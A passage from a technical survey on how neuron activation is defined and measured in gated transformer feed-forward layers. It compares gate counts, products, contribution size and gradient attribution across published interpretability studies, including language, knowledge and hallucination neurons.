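If $r$ is the same in all languages, counting products multiplies every difference between languages by $2r-1$. At $r=1$ the product count equals the gate count. At $r=0.8$ the rates for neuron D become 56% for French and 23% for the rest, and its entropy rises to 1.88. At $r=0.5$ the differences vanish, and below that they change sign. Real gates and up values needn't be independent, and the sign of a neuron's up value could track French better than its gate does. LAPE on gates would miss that neuron, and LAPE on products would find it only if its stored sign happened to be right.

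### Why a total count of positive products is always about half

The sign flip also affects studies that count active neurons over a whole model. Random initialisation makes both versions of a neuron equally likely, so each neuron's product on any given token is in effect equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the other neurons. In a model with 2.29 million neurons, about 1.15 million products should then be positive, with a standard deviation of only about 760. The same applies to the number of positive up values. Both counts vary too little to provide much information about the prompt.

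Yang and colleagues almost certainly counted open gates in their study of step-by-step prompts. They reported totals of about 820,000 and 790,000 active neurons on the multiple-choice algebra questions of AQuA, which are 36% and 34% of the 2.29 million feed-forward neurons in LLaMA 3.1 70B. If they had counted positive products or positive up values, both totals would be much higher and the gap of 30,000 between them would be much smaller.

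On that reading, step-by-step prompts close a little over 1% of the model's gates on AQuA. Most of the change is in the last third of the model, where Yang and colleagues find more active neurons on tasks with a fixed set of answers, including AQuA, and fewer on open-ended tasks such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. So the total on AQuA falls even though the count in the later layers rises. The researchers suggest that step-by-step prompts focus the model's processing on fewer, more relevant neurons in open-ended tasks. That may be right, but fewer open gates don't imply less activity, since the gates that remain open could have larger outputs or be multiplied by larger up values.

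### From languages to code and concepts

LAPE can be applied to any labelled texts. Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, applied it to eleven programming languages and English, using up to 50,000 code files or articles for each. They kept the original definition of an active neuron as one whose gate output is above zero. The 95th-percentile thresholds were 0.531 for CodeLlama 7B and 0.554 for Llama 3.1 8B, close to Tang and colleagues' figure. Because the default settings selected very different numbers of neurons for different languages, they took an equal number for each, around 400 in the main comparison.

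In Llama 3.1, switching off a programming language's neurons usually raised perplexity most in that language. The method worked poorly for C# and Java, whose internal representations are the most similar to those of the other languages, so they may have few exclusive neurons. In CodeLlama, only English had neurons with a clearly separate effect, and switching off more than 12,500 neurons sometimes hurt other languages more than the intended one. Kargaran and colleagues suspect this is because CodeLlama started from Llama 2 and was then trained mostly on code. They also warn that LAPE depends heavily on its thresholds.

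The C# result points to LAPE's dependence on the set of languages being compared. The list of French neurons changes with the other languages in the set. Adding Spanish, Italian and Portuguese raises the entropy of every neuron that responds to Romance languages in general, even though the neurons themselves are unchanged.

Another response to weak separation is to study the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to 15 languages, mainly in Llama 3.2 1B. Its autoencoders rebuild the output of each feed-forward layer, after the gate and up values have been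 combined, so the researchers don't have to choose between the two branches. Using a modified LAPE, they found 540 features specific to one language among about two million. Some had narrow meanings, such as a Korean feature for King Sejong and the invention of the Hangul alphabet.

The baseline was LAPE neurons, with activation measured at the gate. Suppressing the features mostly hurt the intended language, while suppressing the neurons affected other languages more. Counting active features identified the language of a text almost as well as fastText, a standard classifier, while counting open gates did poorly. In Gemma 2, however, the two counts performed about equally well overall.

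The comparison of suppression effects is somewhat biased against the neurons. To strengthen or suppress a neuron, Andrylie and colleagues add a multiple of its largest gate output times its output vector. This leaves out the up value, so the steering depends on the output vector's stored sign, although the selection of neurons doesn't. If a neuron's up value is usually negative on French text, the neuron usually subtracts its output vector there, and the intervention meant to strengthen it pushes in the opposite direction.

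Papers sometimes state only in an appendix which quantity they recorded as a neuron's activation. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, searched for neurons that respond to storytelling in GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their general formula defines a neuron's activation as the output of the activation function, which in a gated layer would be the gate output. But according to their implementation notes, for Gemma and Llama they recorded the input to down_proj, which is the product of the gate output and the up projection.

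This matters because they select neurons by the sign of a correlation. They average each neuron's activation over a text, correlate the averages with ratings of how narrative the texts are, and keep neurons with a rank correlation of at least 0.5, which gives 3,470 neurons in Gemma and 4,157 in Llama. They set aside neurons with correlations of −0.5 or lower as "anti-narrative". But that sign is arbitrary in a gated layer, so those neurons are just as good candidates as the ones they kept. The sign has a fixed meaning only in GPT-2, which has no separate up branch.

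The neurons that Liu and colleagues selected do have a real effect. Switching them off raised prediction loss more on texts that were more narrative, with a correlation of 0.65 in both gated models, compared with almost zero for random neurons. But the sign rule probably left some relevant neurons off the list. Selecting by absolute correlation would fix that, and selecting on gate outputs would make the sign meaningful.

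### What an open gate leaves out

Counting open gates ignores the size of the gate output. A neuron whose gate pre-activation is 0.1 on most French tokens can have the same LAPE score as one whose pre-activation is 5, although its gate output is almost 100 times smaller (about 0.05 compared with 5).

Zero is also a less natural boundary for SiLU than it was for ReLU. A SwiGLU neuron's gate output is 0.052 at $g=0.1$ and −0.048 at $g=-0.1$, so for the same up value the neuron writes almost the same amount in opposite directions. Near $g=-1.28$, where SiLU reaches its minimum, the gate counts as closed, but its output is about five times as large in magnitude as at $g=0.1$, where it counts as open. Counting how often the gate is open works better for neurons whose pre-activations vary widely, because fewer of their values fall near zero.

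LAPE ignores the up value, so it can select a neuron that responds to French but, like neuron A, writes almost nothing because its up value is near zero. It can also miss a neuron that does have an effect. Suppose a neuron's gate is open on 60% of tokens in every language, but its up value is around 3 on French text and 0.01 on everything else. The neuron writes almost exclusively on French text, but its gate count is uniform across languages, so its entropy is 1.95.

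Ablating a list of neurons together shows only whether the list as a whole matters. The damage could come from a fraction of them, and the test leaves out any neurons that LAPE missed. A simple safeguard is to record the size of each selected neuron's contribution on the language it was selected for and drop the neurons that contribute almost nothing. Finding the missed neurons requires a second search that includes the up value.

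### Replacing zero with a percentile

In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) object to the zero threshold because negative activations can carry information too. They define a neuron as the output of the non-linear function, so they also read the gate. Alongside LAPE, they tried a method that ranks neurons by how often their activation exceeds a 90th percentile in a given language.

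Their formula sets the threshold at the neuron's own 90th percentile in the language being scored. Taken literally, the formula would have every neuron exceed its threshold on about 10% of tokens, so all scores would tie. The accompanying text refers to the overall distribution of activations, which would avoid the tie if that distribution pools many neurons. The method still doesn't compare a neuron's scores across languages, so a neuron with large gate outputs in every language could qualify as a Hindi neuron. This may be why the method's selections hardly overlap with LAPE's.

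LAPE's comparison across languages could use each neuron's 90th percentile gate output, over all languages pooled, as the threshold. One would count how often the neuron exceeds it in each language and compute the entropy as before. With seven equally large corpora, a neuron whose highest tenth of gate outputs all occur on French text would exceed the threshold on 70% of French tokens and on none in the other languages. This would also take the size of the gate output into account to some extent, since a barely open gate would no longer count if the neuron often opens further. It wouldn't work for products, because a sign flip exchanges the top tenth of the values with the bottom tenth.

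Mondal and colleagues tested whether language neurons can improve cross-lingual transfer, in which a model learns a task in English and then performs it in another language. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B on English data. At test time, they replaced the activations of the target language's neurons with a fixed value, either zero or the neuron's mean, 10th percentile or 90th percentile on that language's text. On XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the gains were below one percentage point, and many settings did worse than no intervention. Fine-tuning only the language neurons didn't help either.

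The results for XQuAD, a question-answering test, vary more. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers for Llama 3.1.

| Neurons and fixed value | Vietnamese | Hindi | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| no intervention | 41 | 38 | 56 |
| LAPE neurons, mean | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| LAPE neurons, zero | 32 | 23 | 33 |
| LAPE neurons, 10th percentile | 10 | 37 | 33 |
| percentile neurons, mean | 39 | 34 | 61 |
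| percentile neurons, zero | 42 | 38 | 55 |
| percentile neurons, 10th percentile | 36 | 31 | 50 |

The one notable gain is in Chinese, where the score rises from 56 to 61 with percentile-selected neurons, but the same intervention lowers the scores in Hindi and Vietnamese. Mondal and colleagues conclude that neither method gives a consistent improvement. They suspect that the neurons also contribute to the task, and that setting them to a fixed value overwrites this contribution. This is evidence against a practical use of language neurons, but not against reading the gate in particular, since they didn't test neurons selected by any other reading.

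They also conclude that setting activations to zero does little harm to task performance, and that zero may therefore not be a true "off" value. The table supports the first conclusion only for the percentile neurons. Zeroing the LAPE neurons lowers performance by between 9 and 23 points, so LAPE seems to identify neurons that are necessary for answering questions in these languages.

In a SwiGLU layer, zero is the only gate output that switches a neuron off regardless of its up value. If a gate is closed on more than 10% of tokens, the 10th percentile of its output lies between −0.28 and 0. Fixing the gate output $s$ at −0.2, for example, makes the product $-0.2\,u$ on every token, so the neuron writes its up value with the sign reversed, even on tokens where its gate would have been almost fully closed. That could explain why fixing the gate output at its 10th percentile often does more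 damage than fixing it at zero.

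## Reading the product: what a neuron writes

A neuron's output vector is the same on every token, so what the neuron adds to the residual stream varies only with the product $a=s\,u$. If two tokens give the same product, the neuron adds the same vector on both, even if its gate value $s$ is large on one and small on the other. Later layers never receive $s$ or $u$ separately. The product is therefore the natural definition of activation for studying a neuron's effect on the model's output.

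### Ranking neurons by their effect on a token

The effect of a neuron on a predicted token depends on its product and on the direction of its output vector. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, combined the two into one score, which they used to find the neurons behind a factual answer. Let $h$ be the residual stream just before the feed-forward layer adds its output, $w$ the correct next token, $v$ the neuron's output vector and $m$ the coefficient that multiplies it. The score is the log-probability increase

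$$\mathrm{Imp}=\log p(w\mid h+m\,v)-\log p(w\mid h)$$

Yu and Ananiadou get each probability by multiplying the vector by the unembedding matrix and applying a softmax, as if the model ended at that layer. The score requires only one forward pass per sentence and no gradients, so it is practical to compute for every neuron.

Their formula for $m$ comes from the older layer, with a single input vector and a non-linear function. They give no separate version for Llama-7B, although it has SwiGLU layers. The method relies on the vectors $m\,v$ adding up to the layer's output, which in a SwiGLU layer they do only if $m$ is the product. If $m$ were the gate output, the vectors would have the wrong lengths, and those of neurons with a negative up value would point in the opposite direction. The Llama results therefore probably use the product, but the formula doesn't confirm it.

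Yu and Ananiadou use a toy vocabulary of four tokens to show why the coefficient alone is a poor guide. The tokens' scores before the softmax are 1, 2, 3 and 4, which gives the first token a probability of 3%. The table shows how that probability changes when a neuron adds different amounts to the four scores.

| Added to the four scores | New probability of the first token |
|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 20% |
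| 6, 4, 4, 4 | 20% |
| 6, 2, 2, 2 | 64% |
| −6, −2, −2, −2 | below 0.1% |

The second row has larger numbers than the first but the same effect, because adding the same amount to every token's logit doesn't change the softmax output. The third row doubles the coefficient of the first, and the fourth row reverses the sign of the third.

The general case follows from the definition of the softmax. Let $b_j$ be the dot product of the neuron's output vector with the unembedding of token $j$, and let $p_j$ be that token's probability before the neuron adds anything. Then

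$$\mathrm{Imp}=m\,b_w-\log\sum_j p_j\,e^{m b_j}\;\approx\; m\Big(b_w-\sum_j p_j\,b_j\Big)$$

where the approximation holds for small contributions. The bracket measures how much more the output vector favours the correct token than it favours, on average, the tokens that the model already expects. A neuron with a product of 0.2 and a bracket of 2 scores about 0.4, while one with a product of 3 and a bracket of 0.05 scores only about 0.15. So a neuron with a modest product can rank high if its output vector is specific to the right token. The score also survives the sign flip and the rescaling, since neither edit changes the contribution $m\,v$.

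To test the score, Yu and Ananiadou collected 3,141 sentences in which the correct next token was a language, capital, country, colour, number or month and was among Llama-7B's top ten predictions. For each sentence they selected ten of the model's 352,256 feed-forward neurons, set their parameters to zero and ran the model again. They repeated this for several ranking rules and did the same with GPT-2 large on 1,350 sentences. The table gives the average probability of the correct token.

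| Rule for choosing the ten neurons | Llama-7B | GPT-2 large |
|---|---|---|
| no neurons zeroed | 21.5% | 7.1% |
| log-probability increase | 9.2% | 3.4% |
| probability increase | 10.0% | 3.7% |
| log probability of the token from $m\,v$ alone | 10.8% | 3.6% |
| absolute coefficient divided by the token's rank | 13.0% | 4.0% |
| token's rank alone | 18.1% | 5.8% |
| length of the output vector | 21.3% | 7.1% |
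| size of the contribution | 22.6% | 8.1% |
| absolute coefficient | 22.9% | 8.6% |

(The token's rank is its position when the output vector alone orders the vocabulary.)

Zeroing ten neurons cut the correct token's probability in Llama-7B by more than half, but zeroing the ten with the largest coefficients raised it slightly. Yu and Ananiadou suggest that neurons with large coefficients often support competing tokens. The test favours their score somewhat, because the score estimates what the test measures. Still, the last two rows are a clear reason not to treat a large product, or even a large contribution, as evidence that a neuron matters for a particular answer.

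In Llama-7B, negative scores cancel most of the positive ones. The positive scores of feed-forward neurons add up to between 69 and 91, depending on the type of answer, but the total over all neurons is only between 2.5 and 6.5. Yu and Ananiadou point out that the top 100 neurons have about the same combined score as all neurons together. The other neurons still have large positive and negative effects, but these nearly balance.

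A direct score also misses neurons that affect the answer through later layers. In Llama-7B, the neurons selected by log-probability increase all lie in layers 17 to 31. To find influential neurons in earlier layers, Yu and Ananiadou searched for feed-forward neurons whose contributions line up with the input vectors of important units in later attention layers. Zeroing 1,000 of these in the shallower layers of Llama-7B reduced the correct token's probability by about 95%, compared with about 1% for random neurons. So a neuron with a low direct score may still matter, especially in the first half of the model.

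### Describing neurons by the texts that activate them

Researchers also use the product to find out what a neuron responds to. They run the model on a large corpus, collect the texts on which the neuron's product is largest, and look for a common theme. Geva and colleagues did this by hand for 160 neurons, and language models can now describe every neuron in a model.

Ye and colleagues used SAEBench, a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, to compare neurons described in this way with autoencoder features, treating the products of a feed-forward layer as features. In the automatic interpretation test, GPT-4o reads texts with a feature's activations marked, writes a short explanation, and uses it to predict which of 14 new texts activate the feature. In sparse probing, a classifier tries to recognise a property such as sentiment from only a few features. The table gives the results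 for layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Features | Automatic interpretation | Sparse probing | Variance of the layer's output explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| all products | 0.751 | 0.876 | 100% |
| ten largest products per token | 0.807 | 0.832 | 24% |
| sparse autoencoder | 0.817 | 0.879 | 59% |
| all products, randomly initialised model | 0.656 | 0.837 | 100% |

The ten largest products are almost as easy to explain as the autoencoder's features, but they account for only 24% of the variance in what the layer writes. Using all the products accounts for all of the variance but lowers the explanation score. The reported uncertainties on automatic interpretation are around ±0.25, larger than any difference in that column, so the ordering is uncertain. The scores are also hard to interpret in absolute terms. Ye and colleagues state that exactly two of the 14 test texts activate the feature. If so,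 a judge that called every text inactive would score 12 out of 14, or 0.857, so the random model is a better reference point than zero or one half.

The autoencoder has a larger lead on spurious correlation removal, which tests whether deleting a few features makes a classifier stop relying on a misleading cue. It scores 0.219, against 0.048 for all products and 0.053 for the random model. Ye and colleagues treat this test with caution because its results change a lot with the number of deleted features. On balance, their results support using neurons as a serious baseline for explaining activations, but give less support for using them to isolate and remove a concept.

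They also ran a small human evaluation on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. One of the researchers looked at ten top texts for each of 50 features per method, without knowing where the features came from.

| Features | Surface pattern | Concept | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| all products | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| ten largest products per token | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| sparse autoencoder | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| transcoder | 16 | 11 | 23 |

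(A transcoder is a sparse network that learns to imitate the whole feed-forward layer.)

The four methods found nearly the same number of concepts, but the transcoder found more surface patterns, such as a particular word. The annotator could not recognise any pattern in roughly two thirds or more of the features from the first three methods. The evaluation used one annotator and 50 features per method, which is enough to rule out a large advantage for autoencoders but not a moderate one.

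Ye and colleagues count a neuron as active only when its product is positive. This rule suits an autoencoder, whose features are never negative, but it ignores a gated neuron's negative products. Suppose a neuron's product reaches −6 on legal texts and never exceeds 0.3 on anything else. The rule would select the texts with products near 0.3, which may have nothing in common, and the neuron would look uninterpretable. If its sign were flipped, the same neuron would clearly look like one that responds to legal texts.

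The rule also means that we learn little from calling many neurons "active". A neuron's stored sign is arbitrary, so about half of all neurons have positive products on more than half of tokens, and almost every text contains at least one token that activates a given neuron in this half. Keeping only the ten largest products per token removes most of these weak activations, which could explain why it improves the explanation score. But Ye and colleagues choose the ten by absolute value, so about half of them should be negative and therefore not count as active. Both problems put the neurons at a disadvantage to the autoencoder, so a rule that used both signs might narrow the gap.

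Ye and colleagues have a variant whose formula multiplies each product by the length of its output vector before choosing the ten. This would test whether contribution size selects better features, but according to their implementation notes, the lengths enter only after the selection. The variant explains exactly the same share of the variance, 0.238, which fits the notes.

**Keeping both signs.** Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, which describes all 458,752 feed-forward neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They defined a neuron's activation as the product and collected two sets of texts for each neuron, one with its most positive values and one with its most negative. Each set gets its own description, so a sign flip would only swap the two descriptions.

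The process has four steps:

1. Search a corpus of chatbot conversations and web pages for the texts with the most extreme products of each sign.
2. Show 10 to 20 of these texts to a language model with the strongly activating tokens marked, and sample 25 candidate descriptions.
3. Give each candidate to a second model, which uses it to predict the neuron's activation on every token of other texts.
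4. Keep the candidate whose predictions correlate best with the real activations.

On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions had an average correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for descriptions by a human expert. The second model had learned from similar automatic descriptions, which may have raised their scores. With a model that had no such training, both correlations were lower, but the automatic descriptions still scored slightly higher, at 0.38 compared with 0.34.

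A neuron's positive and negative products often have related meanings. One published example has its most negative products on texts about the Pacific Northwest, including Portland and Puget Sound, and its most positive products on the word "east" and related terms, as in "eastern Sierra" and "east coast". Someone who read only the positive texts would describe this as a neuron for the east, but it seems to distinguish east from west. A dataset that stores only each neuron's highest activations omits the most negative texts for every neuron.

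Even when top texts are collected separately for positive and negative products, a set can mix two kinds of input, because a product is positive when the gate and up values are both positive or both negative. Sorting the texts by the signs of these two values separates them.

The most extreme texts also represent only a small part of a neuron's behaviour. Choi and colleagues note that neurons with a strong influence on an output often have activations outside the range that their descriptions cover. They also found neurons with Bible-related descriptions that were active on unrelated prompts. This fits Yu and Ananiadou's finding that a neuron doesn't need a large product to affect a token. A description from top texts is most reliable on tokens where the product is close to its extremes, so a researcher who uses one to explain a particular output should first check how large the product is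 there.

### Measuring the size of the contribution

The product has an arbitrary scale, and multiplying its absolute value by the length of the output vector removes the problem. The result, the size of the contribution, became a definition of activation through work on making models faster. A program can skip a neuron that adds almost nothing to the layer's output. With ReLU, it can skip every neuron whose activation is exactly zero, but SiLU is almost never exactly zero. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *ReLU² Wins*, therefore proposed to call a neuron active when the length of the vector it writes exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$:

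$$\|a_i\,w_{\text{out},i}\|_2=|a_i|\,\|w_{\text{out},i}\|_2>\epsilon$$

The term "activation value" sometimes means the gate output alone. A neuron with an up value of zero writes nothing, however large its activation value is in this sense.

In LLaMA-2 7B, Zhang and colleagues found that most neurons write very short vectors on any given token and a few write long ones. The average length also increases with depth, so a single threshold for the whole model would count too few neurons in the early layers. To choose thresholds, they measured the error that comes from leaving out the weak neurons. If $D$ is the set of neurons below the threshold, the error is

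$$\mathrm{CETT}=\frac{\big\|\sum_{i\in D}a_i\,w_{\text{out},i}\big\|_2}{\|\mathrm{FFN}(x)\|_2}$$

CETT stands for "cumulative errors of tail truncation". A researcher sets the largest acceptable error and searches for the highest threshold that stays within it. Leaving out the weakest 70% of neurons on each token gave an error of only 0.2 and lowered LLaMA-2's average benchmark performance by about 1%. Leaving out 95% lowered performance by more than 5%.

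Under this definition, the inactive neurons are those we can remove from the layer on this token while staying within a stated error. Counting positive gates or positive products doesn't give "active" this practical meaning. A researcher has to choose the threshold, but can report it and justify it by the size of the error.

**Neurons associated with hallucination.** Interpretability researchers have since taken up contribution size, most visibly to study hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, reject the raw activation because it leaves out the length of the output vector. They divide the size of each neuron's contribution by the length of the layer's whole output:

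$$r_j=\frac{|a_j|\,\|w_{\text{out},j}\|_2}{\|\mathrm{FFN}(x)\|_2}$$

Gao and colleagues describe the ratio as the fraction of the information flow that comes from the neuron, but it can exceed 1 because contributions can cancel. If two neurons write vectors of length 3 and 2 in opposite directions, the output has length 1 and the ratios are 3 and 2. The ratio is also large when a layer writes very little overall, even if the neuron hardly changes the residual stream.

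To find the neurons, Gao and colleagues sampled ten answers to each trivia question and kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. They averaged each neuron's ratio over the tokens of the actual answer and, separately, over the remaining tokens. They then trained a logistic regression to recognise the answer tokens of false responses, with a penalty on weight size that pushed most weights to zero. They called the neurons with positive weights "H-Neurons".

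In Llama 3.1 8B, the selection contains about 0.02 neurons per thousand, or roughly nine in the whole model. A classifier using only these neurons recognised false answers to new trivia questions with 70.1% accuracy, compared with 56.1% for the same number of random neurons. On biomedical questions it reached 66.0% against 52.9%. But on questions about invented things, such as a medicine that doesn't exist, it did worse than the random neurons, at 43.1% against 50.6%, so the signal in this model doesn't carry over to every kind of hallucination. In Llama 3.3 70B, the selected neurons did much better than random ones on questions about invented things, at 96.7% against 69.6%.

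These results don't show that contribution size works better than the plain product, since the only comparison is with random neurons. The length of each neuron's output vector is constant, so a logistic regression without a penalty could absorb it into the neuron's weight, and it would make no difference. With a penalty, the length matters because a neuron with large contributions needs only a small weight to influence the prediction, so the classifier tends to select neurons that write a lot. This is reasonable if the goal is to change the model's behaviour later, but it could exclude neurons that write less and predict hallucinations just as well.

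Gao and colleagues' results also appear to conflict with Yu and Ananiadou's finding that contribution size is useless for selecting neurons, but the two studies used size differently. Contribution size measures how much a neuron writes, but not in which direction. Yu and Ananiadou ranked neurons by size alone, so their ranking used no information about the correct answer. Gao and colleagues gave a classifier the sizes together with labels for true and false answers, and the labels determined which neurons to keep. Their measure still can't distinguish a neuron that pushes towards an answer from one that pushes away from it by the same amount.

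**CETT refers to several quantities.** Gao and colleagues call their ratio CETT, although Zhang and colleagues introduced that name for the error from removing a whole set of neurons. Later studies of hallucination also use the name. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) computes the ratio for 1.77 million neurons in a 64-layer model and averages it separately over each field of a generated reference, to look for neurons tied to errors in that field. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) tests whether such neurons transfer between domains. Its formula omits the absolute value and the division, and it expands the abbreviation as "Contribution Estimation Through Token-level Traits".

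| Source | What CETT measures | Can it be negative? | Relative to the layer's output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | combined output of all neurons below a threshold | no | yes |
| Gao and colleagues | contribution size of one neuron | no | yes |
| *Where Fake Citations Are Made* | contribution size of one neuron | no | yes |
| *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* | product times the length of the output vector | yes | no |

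The missing absolute value could change which neurons a study finds. If the code follows the formula, a sign flip reverses a neuron's values on every token, and the classifier learns the same weight with the opposite sign. Gao and colleagues' procedure keeps only neurons with positive weights, so it would drop the flipped neuron even though the model behaves exactly as before. Without the division, the measure also gives late layers more influence, because Zhang and colleagues found that neurons there write longer vectors. A study that reports CETT should therefore state the formula it used.

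### Which neurons change when the product replaces the gate

Of the three invented neurons from the first section, with output vectors of equal length, a rule that counts open gates selects A and B, while a rule that requires an absolute product above 1 selects B and C. The second rule excludes neuron A ($g=2$, $u=0.1$), although its strong gate response may be what researchers studying language neurons want to detect. The same rule includes neuron C ($g=-1$, $u=-5$) because the large magnitude of its up value compensates for a slightly negative gate output.

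The neurons that enter when activation is measured by the product instead of the gate mostly have gate pre-activations not far below zero. SiLU never falls below about −0.28, so a neuron with a closed gate needs an up value of magnitude at least 3.6 to reach a product of magnitude 1. At $g=-5$, where the gate output is about −0.03, it needs an up value of magnitude about 30. Neurons can drop out however far their gates open, because an up value close enough to zero makes the product negligible.

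## Scoring neurons by gradients: does the branch matter?

An attribution score measures how much a chosen output depends on a neuron. In a gated layer, computing it requires choosing which value to vary, even though the score seems to avoid the choice between the gate and the product. Two studies of Llama models vary the up value, because the first found that this selects better neurons than varying the gate output. That finding is puzzling, since the formula in both papers gives the same score for either branch.

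### Knowledge neurons in BERT

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, developed the method to find the neurons behind individual facts in BERT, an older language model that fills in blanks. They gave the model a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and recorded the probability of the correct answer, Dublin. BERT-base has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each. Each neuron has a single input vector, so it has only one activation to vary.

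Let $F(z)$ be the probability of the correct answer when we fix one neuron's activation at $z$, at the position of the blank, and let the rest of the model run normally. If the neuron's actual activation is $\bar z$, its attribution score is

$$\mathrm{Attr}=\bar z\int_0^1 F'(\alpha\,\bar z)\,d\alpha\;\approx\;\frac{\bar z}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}F'\!\left(\tfrac{k}{m}\,\bar z\right)$$

This is integrated gradients applied to a single neuron, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of the neuron's actual activation. Programs compute the sum on the right, which approximates the integral. Dai and colleagues use $m=20$ steps.

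The slope at the actual activation alone can be misleading, because a probability flattens out as it approaches one. Suppose that $F(z)=\sigma(3z)$ and the actual activation is 2. The neuron raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.998, but the slope at $z=2$ is almost zero, and multiplying it by the activation gives a score of only 0.015. Averaging the slope over sixteen evenly spaced steps from 0 to 2, then multiplying by the activation, gives 0.451, close to the true increase of 0.498. Ten steps give 0.423.

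The exact integral has a simple meaning. By the fundamental theorem of calculus,

$$\mathrm{Attr}=F(\bar z)-F(0)$$

which is the probability that the model loses when we set the neuron to zero. With enough steps, the score of a single neuron is therefore its zero-ablation effect.

Dai and colleagues turn the scores into a short list of neurons for each fact:

1. Score the neurons on several prompts that express the same fact in different words.
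2. For each prompt, keep the neurons that score more than 0.2 times the highest score.
3. Keep the neurons that pass on at least 70% of the prompts.
4. Raise or lower that percentage in steps of five points until the facts of each relation, such as "capital of", have between two and five neurons on average.

The third step should remove neurons that respond to the wording of one prompt. The researchers applied the procedure to 27,738 facts from 34 relations and compared it with a baseline that scores each neuron by its raw activation instead of by attribution.

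| | Attribution | Raw activation |
|---|---|---|
| neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| neurons in common, two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| neurons in common, two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| change in the answer's probability with the neurons at zero | −29.0% | −1.5% |
| change in the answer's probability with the neurons doubled | +31.2% | −1.3% |

Ranking neurons by raw activation mostly selects ones that fire strongly on every input. Nearly half of the neurons it selects for one fact are also selected for a fact with a different relation, and switching them off barely changes the answer. Yu and Ananiadou found a similar result for large coefficients in Llama-7B.

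The zero-ablation comparison gives attribution an advantage, as it did Yu and Ananiadou's score. Doubling the neurons' activations is a fairer test because it takes them outside the range that the integral covers, and attribution does just as well on that test.

### The move to gated layers

Chen, Dejl and Toni (2024), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, adapted the method to Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which have gated layers. To study answers longer than one word, they turned each question into a multiple-choice question and asked the model for the letter of the correct option, so that the target was again the probability of one token. They put each question in three templates and shuffled the options to reduce the influence of any particular letter.

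They built two datasets. The first has 552 high-school exam questions in biology, physics, chemistry, mathematics, computer science and geography. The second has 600 questions in Arabic, English, French, Japanese, Russian and Chinese, about facts such as a person's birthplace or a company's headquarters.

After computing attribution scores with 16 steps, Chen and colleagues apply two filters. The first multiplies a neuron's score by

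$$\log\frac{|C|}{n+1}$$

where $|C|$ is the number of questions and $n$ is the number of questions on which the neuron scores above a threshold. With 600 questions, a neuron that passes on only one gets a factor of 5.7, and a neuron that passes on 299 gets 0.69. The second filter removes "common neurons", which pass on more than 30% of the questions. Many of these are in the last layers, and their output vectors promote common words, punctuation marks or option letters such as B and C.

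To evaluate a selection of neurons, the researchers boost or suppress them and measure the percentage change in the correct answer's probability, both on the questions used to select the neurons and on unrelated questions. The probability change ratio is the first change divided by the second. A ratio of 1 means that the neurons affect both sets of questions equally. The table gives the ratios for Llama-2-7B.

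| Selection | Domains, boosted | Domains, suppressed | Languages, boosted | Languages, suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random neurons | 1.0 | 0.55 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| highest activations | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Dai and colleagues' method, on multiple-choice questions | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 1.8 |
| attribution without the first filter | 2.5 | 1.1 | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| full method, common neurons kept | 2.8 | 1.8 | 10.4 | 8.5 |
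| full method | 4.4 | 5.6 | 41.2 | 36.0 |

Most of the improvement comes from the filters. Without the first filter, suppressing the selected neurons lowers the answer's probability by 83% on related domain questions and by 74% on unrelated ones. With both filters, the reductions are 28% and 5%. The filtered neurons are much more specific, but they have a much smaller effect on related questions.

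The two largest ratios are sensitive to small changes in their denominators, which are close to zero. Suppressing the language neurons lowers the probability by 56.2% on related questions and raises it by 1.56% on unrelated ones. If the unrelated change had been 3%, the ratio would have been about 19. The boost ratio of 41.2 also doesn't match the published averages of 248.64% and 6.91%, which give 36.0.

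Chen and colleagues could take gradients with respect to either the up value, which they write as $f$, or the gate output after SiLU, which they write as $g$ ($s$ here). They chose the up value because it gave better neurons in an ablation study on Llama-2-7B. Their main table doesn't compare the two, since every attribution row that uses their formula uses the up value.

Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025) then adopted the up value because of that result in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*. They looked for neurons in Llama-3-8B that help predict nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. They ran the model on unfinished sentences from the British National Corpus and scored every neuron with 10 integration steps. Within each layer, they took the top 5% of neurons for each sentence, then the 100 that appeared most often for each word class. They used a chi-squared test to remove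 neurons that appeared for each class in proportion to how common that class was.

Saki Norouzi and colleagues report that the remaining neurons reliably predict the class of the next word in new sentences. But the classifier's input is a list of the neurons with high attribution scores, and those scores depend on the word whose probability the method differentiates. The input therefore already contains information about the predicted word, so the result is weaker evidence for grammar neurons than the same accuracy from plain activations would be.

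### Why the two branches give the same score

Let $F(a)$ now be the output we want to explain, as a function of one neuron's product $a=s\,u$. The neuron affects the rest of the model only through this product. If we raise the up value in $m$ steps and hold the gate output fixed, the product at step $k$ is

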